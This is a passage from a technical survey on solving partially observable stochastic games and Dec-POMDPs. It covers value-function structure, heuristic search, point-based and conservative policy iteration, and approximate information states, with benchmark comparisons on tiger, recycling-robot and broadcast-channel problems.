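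Two-player zero-sum games are easier than team problems in the worst case, as long as the horizon is similarly short. A solver can find an equilibrium in exponential time by writing out the whole game tree, which takes exponential space, and then solving a sequence-form linear program. This program has a variable for each sequence of a player's own actions and observations, and solving it takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. For general-sum games, Garrido-Merchán's table gives only the difficulty of finding the best joint policy for a team, not an equilibrium.

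### The shape of the value function

Occupancy states form a continuum, so an algorithm can compute values at only some of them. It can estimate the values at the rest because the value function has a regular shape.

In the single-player tiger problem, let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left. With one move remaining, the value is the largest of the expected rewards for listening, opening the right door and opening the left door:

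V(b) = max(−1, 110b − 100, 10 − 110b).

Its graph is convex and consists of three straight segments. With more moves remaining there are more possible plans, but the expected reward of each is still linear in b, so the value function is still piecewise linear and convex. The same is true for a team, because the expected reward of any fixed joint policy is linear in the occupancy state. Dibangoye and co-authors established this result for teams, and Cunha and colleagues later gave a simpler proof.

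In a zero-sum game, fix player 1's policy for the remaining stages. Player 2 then picks the reply that is worst for player 1, so the value of that policy is a minimum of linear functions, which is concave. Player 1 picks the best policy, so the value of the game is a maximum of concave functions:

V(ξ) = max over Γ of Σ over h² of min over α in Γ of Σ over s and h¹ of ξ(s, h¹, h²) α(s, h¹).

Each set Γ belongs to one policy of player 1, and each α in it gives the payoffs against one reply by player 2. The minimum is inside the sum over h² because player 2 can choose a different reply for each of its own histories.

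The guessing game with two coins has this shape. The value of its last stage, m(r) − m(p) with m(x) = max(x, 2 − 2x), can be rewritten with one concave piece for each of player 1's guesses:

V(p, r) = max( r + min(−p, 2p − 2), 2 − 2r + min(−p, 2p − 2) ).

Earlier algorithms relied mainly on a limit on how steep V can be. Delage and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ten undiscounted stages remain, the values of two occupancy states differ by at most five times the distance between them. The value of a state at distance 0.2 from a known one could therefore be up to 1 higher or lower. *ε-Optimally Solving Zero-Sum POSGs* notes that improving a solution with this kind of estimate can require a linear program with a constraint for every rule the opponent might use. Delage and colleagues kept the program smaller by including only rules that their search had already encountered.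 With the concave pieces, the program can instead use a constraint for each private history and stored linear function.

### Searching between two bounds

Delage and colleagues extend heuristic search value iteration to games in which both players have private information. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value, as in the one-sided games described earlier.

Each run starts from the initial distribution. Player 1 chooses the rule that is best under the upper bound, and player 2 chooses the one that is best under the lower bound, so both are optimistic. Their rules determine the next occupancy state. The run continues until it reaches either a state where the bounds are close enough or the last stage, which the algorithm solves exactly. The algorithm then works back along the same path, tightening the bounds and saving the strategies that support them. The search ends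 when the bounds on the whole game differ by at most a chosen error.

As in the one-sided games, the limit on how steep V can be guarantees that the search ends. But the search may have to visit a number of neighbourhoods that grows exponentially with the number of entries in the occupancy state, so the guarantee does not usefully bound the running time.

Delage and colleagues compared the method with the sequence-form linear program and with CFR+, which repeatedly shifts probability at each of a player's private histories towards actions that would have earned more. The players in these tests have opposed rewards, even in problems originally designed for teams. The table shows how long each method took to reduce its error to 1% of the largest possible gap between what the two players' strategies guarantee, or its remaining error if it did not finish within an hour.

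| Game | Stages | Heuristic search | Sequence-form program | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 4 | 2.6% | 8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Competitive tiger | 4 | 4.8% | 14 minutes | No result |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 4.4% | 3 seconds | 47 minutes |
| Matching pennies | 6 | 8 minutes | 2 seconds | 1 minute |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 4.9% | 13 seconds | 1.5% |
| Recycling robots | 5 | 10.7% | No result | No result |

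The linear program did best in every comparison it finished. Later papers on dynamic programming for these games leave it out of their main comparisons, so they do not show that their methods are best for short games. Dynamic programming is more likely to help when the game tree is too large for the linear program.

### Working from sampled states

Point-based value iteration computes values at a sample of states and uses the resulting linear functions everywhere else. Pineau, Gordon and Thrun introduced it in 2003 for a single decision maker.

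In the tiger problem, a poorly chosen sample can make the algorithm underestimate the value of a belief. Suppose the sample contains only the beliefs 0.5 and 0.85. With one move left, listening is the best action at both, so the algorithm stores only the constant function −1. It therefore assigns a value of −1 to a belief of 0.97, although opening the right-hand door there is worth 6.68. With two moves left, it assigns a value of −2 to a belief of 0.85, when the correct value is 3.72. Adding 0.97 to the sample corrects both errors. The estimate is never too high, because every stored function is the payoff of a real plan.

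Escudie and colleagues adapt the method to zero-sum games:

1. Start with a sample that contains only the initial distribution.
2. Work backwards through the stages. At each sampled state, solve a linear program for the rule that gives player 1 the best guarantee, using the stored functions to value what follows.
3. Store the linear functions for the new rule. This can raise the estimated value but never lower it.
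4. Simulate one stage forward from the sampled states. Add new states that are far from those already in the sample, which can at most double its size.
5. Repeat until the policy is good enough or time runs out.

Their Theorem 7 bounds the exploitability ε of player 1's policy:

ε ≤ 4mδ/(1 − γ)² × [1 + (ℓ + 1)γ^(ℓ+2) − (ℓ + 2)γ^(ℓ+1)].

Here m is the largest reward or loss in one stage, γ is the discount factor, and the stages run from 0 to ℓ. For each history player 2 might have, the planner considers the distribution over the hidden state and player 1's history. The number δ is the greatest distance from any such distribution that can arise to the nearest one in the sample, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries.

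The formula is easier to read as a sum:

ε ≤ 4mδ × [1 + 2γ + 3γ² + … + (ℓ + 1)γ^ℓ].

With rewards between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and ten stages, the bound is about 121δ. Guaranteeing an exploitability of at most 0.1 requires δ to be about 0.0008 or less. Total payoffs in this game lie between about −6.5 and 6.5, so exploitability can't exceed 13. The bound is therefore informative only if δ is below about 0.11. Covering a large space that densely takes a huge number of samples, so in experiments researchers instead estimate exploitability by fixing the computed policy and looking for the opponent's best response.

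Escudie and colleagues also prune the sample and the stored functions to save time. They can control the error from either kind alone, but using both may remove the guarantee. They tested one version without pruning and two with it, each with a two-hour limit. On adversarial tiger with seven stages, the three versions had exploitabilities of 0.00, 0.09 and 0.00, while heuristic search ran out of time and CFR+ ran out of memory. Pursuit games were much harder. In one with four stages, the exploitabilities were 37, 48 and 1, and in another, 95, 9 and 6.

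### Splitting a simultaneous choice

Most of the running time goes into the linear programs that improve each rule. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* replaces each linear program with smaller ones. Its planner chooses player 1's rule and then player 2's, although the players still move at the same time in the game.

After choosing player 1's rule d¹, the planner forms an intermediate state that also records player 1's action:

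ξ′(s, h¹, h², a¹) = ξ(s, h¹, h²) d¹(a¹ | h¹).

No reward arrives at this point. Player 2's rule then completes the stage, producing the reward and the next occupancy state.

The program for player 1 maximises Σ w(h²), the sum over player 2's histories, subject to

w(h²) ≤ Σ over s, h¹ and a¹ of ξ(s, h¹, h²) d¹(a¹ | h¹) α(s, h¹, a¹)

for every history h² and every stored function α in one set Γ. The variable w(h²) is player 2's contribution from that history, weighted by its probability. The solver repeats this for each stored set and keeps the best result.

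In doubled rock-paper-scissors, player 2 has only one history and three replies, so the solver stores three functions. They give the three terms of V₂ in the earlier calculation, and the program chooses player 1's probabilities to maximize the smallest term. The functions describe player 2's replies to any rule player 1 might use, so the solver computes them once and reuses them.

The program for player 2 holds player 1's current rule fixed. Player 1 may have several stored policies for the later stages, and the program finds the mixture of them that minimizes the payoff from player 2's best reply. It can work out that reply separately for each of player 2's histories, so it doesn't need to list whole rules. When working backwards, the solver solves this program first because player 1's program uses its results.

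The paper's abstract describes the improvement as a reduction "from exponential to polynomial". Here, "polynomial" means polynomial in the number of private histories and stored functions, and the number of histories still grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, a recycling robot can have about 10 million action-observation histories at stage ten. According to the newer paper, the method of Escudie and colleagues was also polynomial in this sense. But it used a single program that repeated player 2's possible actions and observations for every stored set, while the sequential version handles them once, in player 2's program.

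The experiments used the same sampling, improvement and pruning procedure for both versions and changed only this update. Each entry gives the running time and the exploitability:

| Game | Stages | Sequential | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial tiger | 7 | 264 s, 0.00 | 485 s, 0.02 |
| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 287 s, 0.02 | 7,648 s, 0.05 |
| Adversarial tiger | 14 | 1,840 s, 0.18 | Out of time |
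| Broadcast channel | 7 | 178 s, 0.00 | 3,298 s, 0.04 |
| Recycling robots | 3 | 27 s, 0.00 | 5 s, 0.00 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 1,616 s, 0.00 | 23,798 s, 0.05 |
| Competitive tiger | 7 | 450 s, 0.08 | 1,685 s, 0.06 |

The sequential version was about 27 times as fast on adversarial tiger with ten stages, but slower on recycling robots with three or four. In the reported figures, its exploitability was slightly higher on competitive tiger with four, five and seven stages, although the paper says it was lower or equal on all the benchmarks.

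### Improving the current policies

*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* presents an algorithm that keeps one policy for each player and concentrates on the occupancy states those policies produce, so it avoids building up a large sample.

In each iteration, the algorithm follows both policies from the start of the game, which gives one occupancy state per stage. It then works back from the last stage. At each state, it solves a linear program for each player to find a better rule against the worst-case opponent, keeping that player's later rules fixed. It then mixes the new rule into the current policy. If a policy chooses heads with probability 0.6 and the new rule always chooses heads, a step size of 0.1 raises the probability to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64.

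The algorithm also mixes in a small amount of uniformly random play. Without it, some histories would have probability zero, and the algorithm would stop improving the rules for them. Both the step size and the amount of random play shrink over time.

A ten-stage game requires 20 linear programs per iteration, one for each player at each stage. This number stays the same from one iteration to the next, whereas the sample in point-based value iteration can double each time it expands. The results again show time and exploitability:

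| Game | Stages | Conservative policy iteration | Point-based value iteration | CFR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 10 | 100 s, 0.01 | 637 s, 0.01 | 380 s, 0.02 |
| Broadcast channel | 100 | 1,920 s, 0.03 | Out of time | 10,042 s, 0.2 |
| Matching pennies | 50 | 217 s, 0 | Out of time | 718 s, 0.03 |
| Recycling robots | 10 | 505 s, 0.07 | 3,232 s, 0.06 | 1,249 s, 0.15 |
| Recycling robots | 100 | 4,180 s, 0.68 | Out of time | 13,087 s, 2 |
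| Adversarial tiger | 10 | 824 s, 0.24 | 956 s, 0.18 | 3,901 s, 0.3 |

The times include measuring exploitability. Conservative policy iteration estimates it from quantities it already computes, but CFR+ needs a separate calculation that takes more time in longer games. The exploitability figures are approximate. In the 100-stage recycling game, an exploitability of 0.68 is about 14% of the game's value of 4.9.

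A solver could not solve a 100-stage game if it had to treat every history separately, but the structure of some games lets it merge many histories that imply the same probabilities. Player histories in matching pennies contain no informative observations, and Delage and colleagues note that the robots' states and observations evolve independently in the recycling game. The results for adversarial tiger stop at ten stages, where point-based value iteration was less exploitable.

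The two 2026 papers do not compare their methods with each other, and the results in their tables don't show which is better. For simultaneous point-based value iteration on adversarial tiger with ten stages, one paper reports 7,648 seconds and an exploitability of 0.05, while the other reports 956 seconds and 0.18.

### Teams that settle for less

Team problems can be difficult even when each joint action has a predictable result. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) studies such problems when the starting state is unknown. Different starting states still lead to different observations, so the number of joint histories can grow exponentially.

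The paper therefore looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of the best joint policy. Its method builds on one that improves one player's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. Each improvement is a problem for a single decision maker, and deterministic dynamics make that problem easier to solve. But teammates can reach an equilibrium that is worse than another available to them, as the coordination game in the first section showed.

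Another approach limits what each player remembers. In *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026), each player keeps one of a fixed number of memory states instead of its full history. The method's running time and memory use are polynomial in the number of states, observations, actions and memory states. The complexity result above implies that such a method can't find the best history-dependent policy in every game.

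The experiments suggest that a problem's size is a poor guide to how much its players need to remember. Cooperative box pushing and Mars rovers have far more states than the two-player tiger problem, but policies that react only to the latest observation work well in both. In the tiger problem, players need to remember more than one observation. Some existing methods found optimal policies faster, but they kept only the last three or four observations, which may not be enough in other problems.

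### Forgetting with a bounded loss

A planner can also compress histories deliberately and calculate how much value it might lose. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues developed this idea in 2022 and called the compressed history an approximate information state. They relax the two conditions for a sufficient summary, so that it only has to predict rewards and the next summary approximately.

Let η be the largest error in the expected reward. Let ζ be the largest error in the probability that the next summary falls in any given set, and let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values in the compressed problem. If e is the largest error in the value, then one step of Bellman's equation gives

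e ≤ η + γ(ζD + e), and so e ≤ (η + γζD)/(1 − γ).

The first term is the error in the current reward, and the second combines the errors in predicting and valuing the next summary. For example, if η and ζ are both 0.01, D is 10 and γ is 0.9, the value is wrong by at most 1. The policy computed from the summary is worse than the best policy by at most twice that amount, because its estimated value may be too high and the best policy's too low.

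A team's coordinator can compress the public record in this way, but it still chooses a rule for every piece of private information, so the players' private histories also have to be short or compressed.

Liu and Zhang (2023) use approximate summaries to find equilibria in games where players share some of their information. They assume that the public belief does not depend on the players' strategies, as in the first class of games with a common belief. They also assume that observations reveal enough about the hidden state that, for any two distributions b and b′ over the state, the resulting distributions of joint observations differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between b and b′.

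A growl that is correct with probability 0.85 satisfies this condition with a fraction of 0.7. For example, if two beliefs about the tiger's location differ by 0.1, the probabilities of hearing it on the left differ by 0.07. A growl that is correct half the time gives a fraction of 0, so it violates the condition.

When observations are informative enough, old ones soon have little effect on the belief. The players can then use a short window of recent public information that needs to grow only slowly as the allowed error shrinks. If the remaining private information is also small, Liu and Zhang's algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. For example, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰ steps for n = 1,000, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

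For zero-sum and common-payoff games, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. For other games, it is an approximate correlated equilibrium or a weaker version in which players decide whether to follow the recommendations before seeing them. Finding a team's best joint policy requires further assumptions, because an equilibrium may give the team a low reward.
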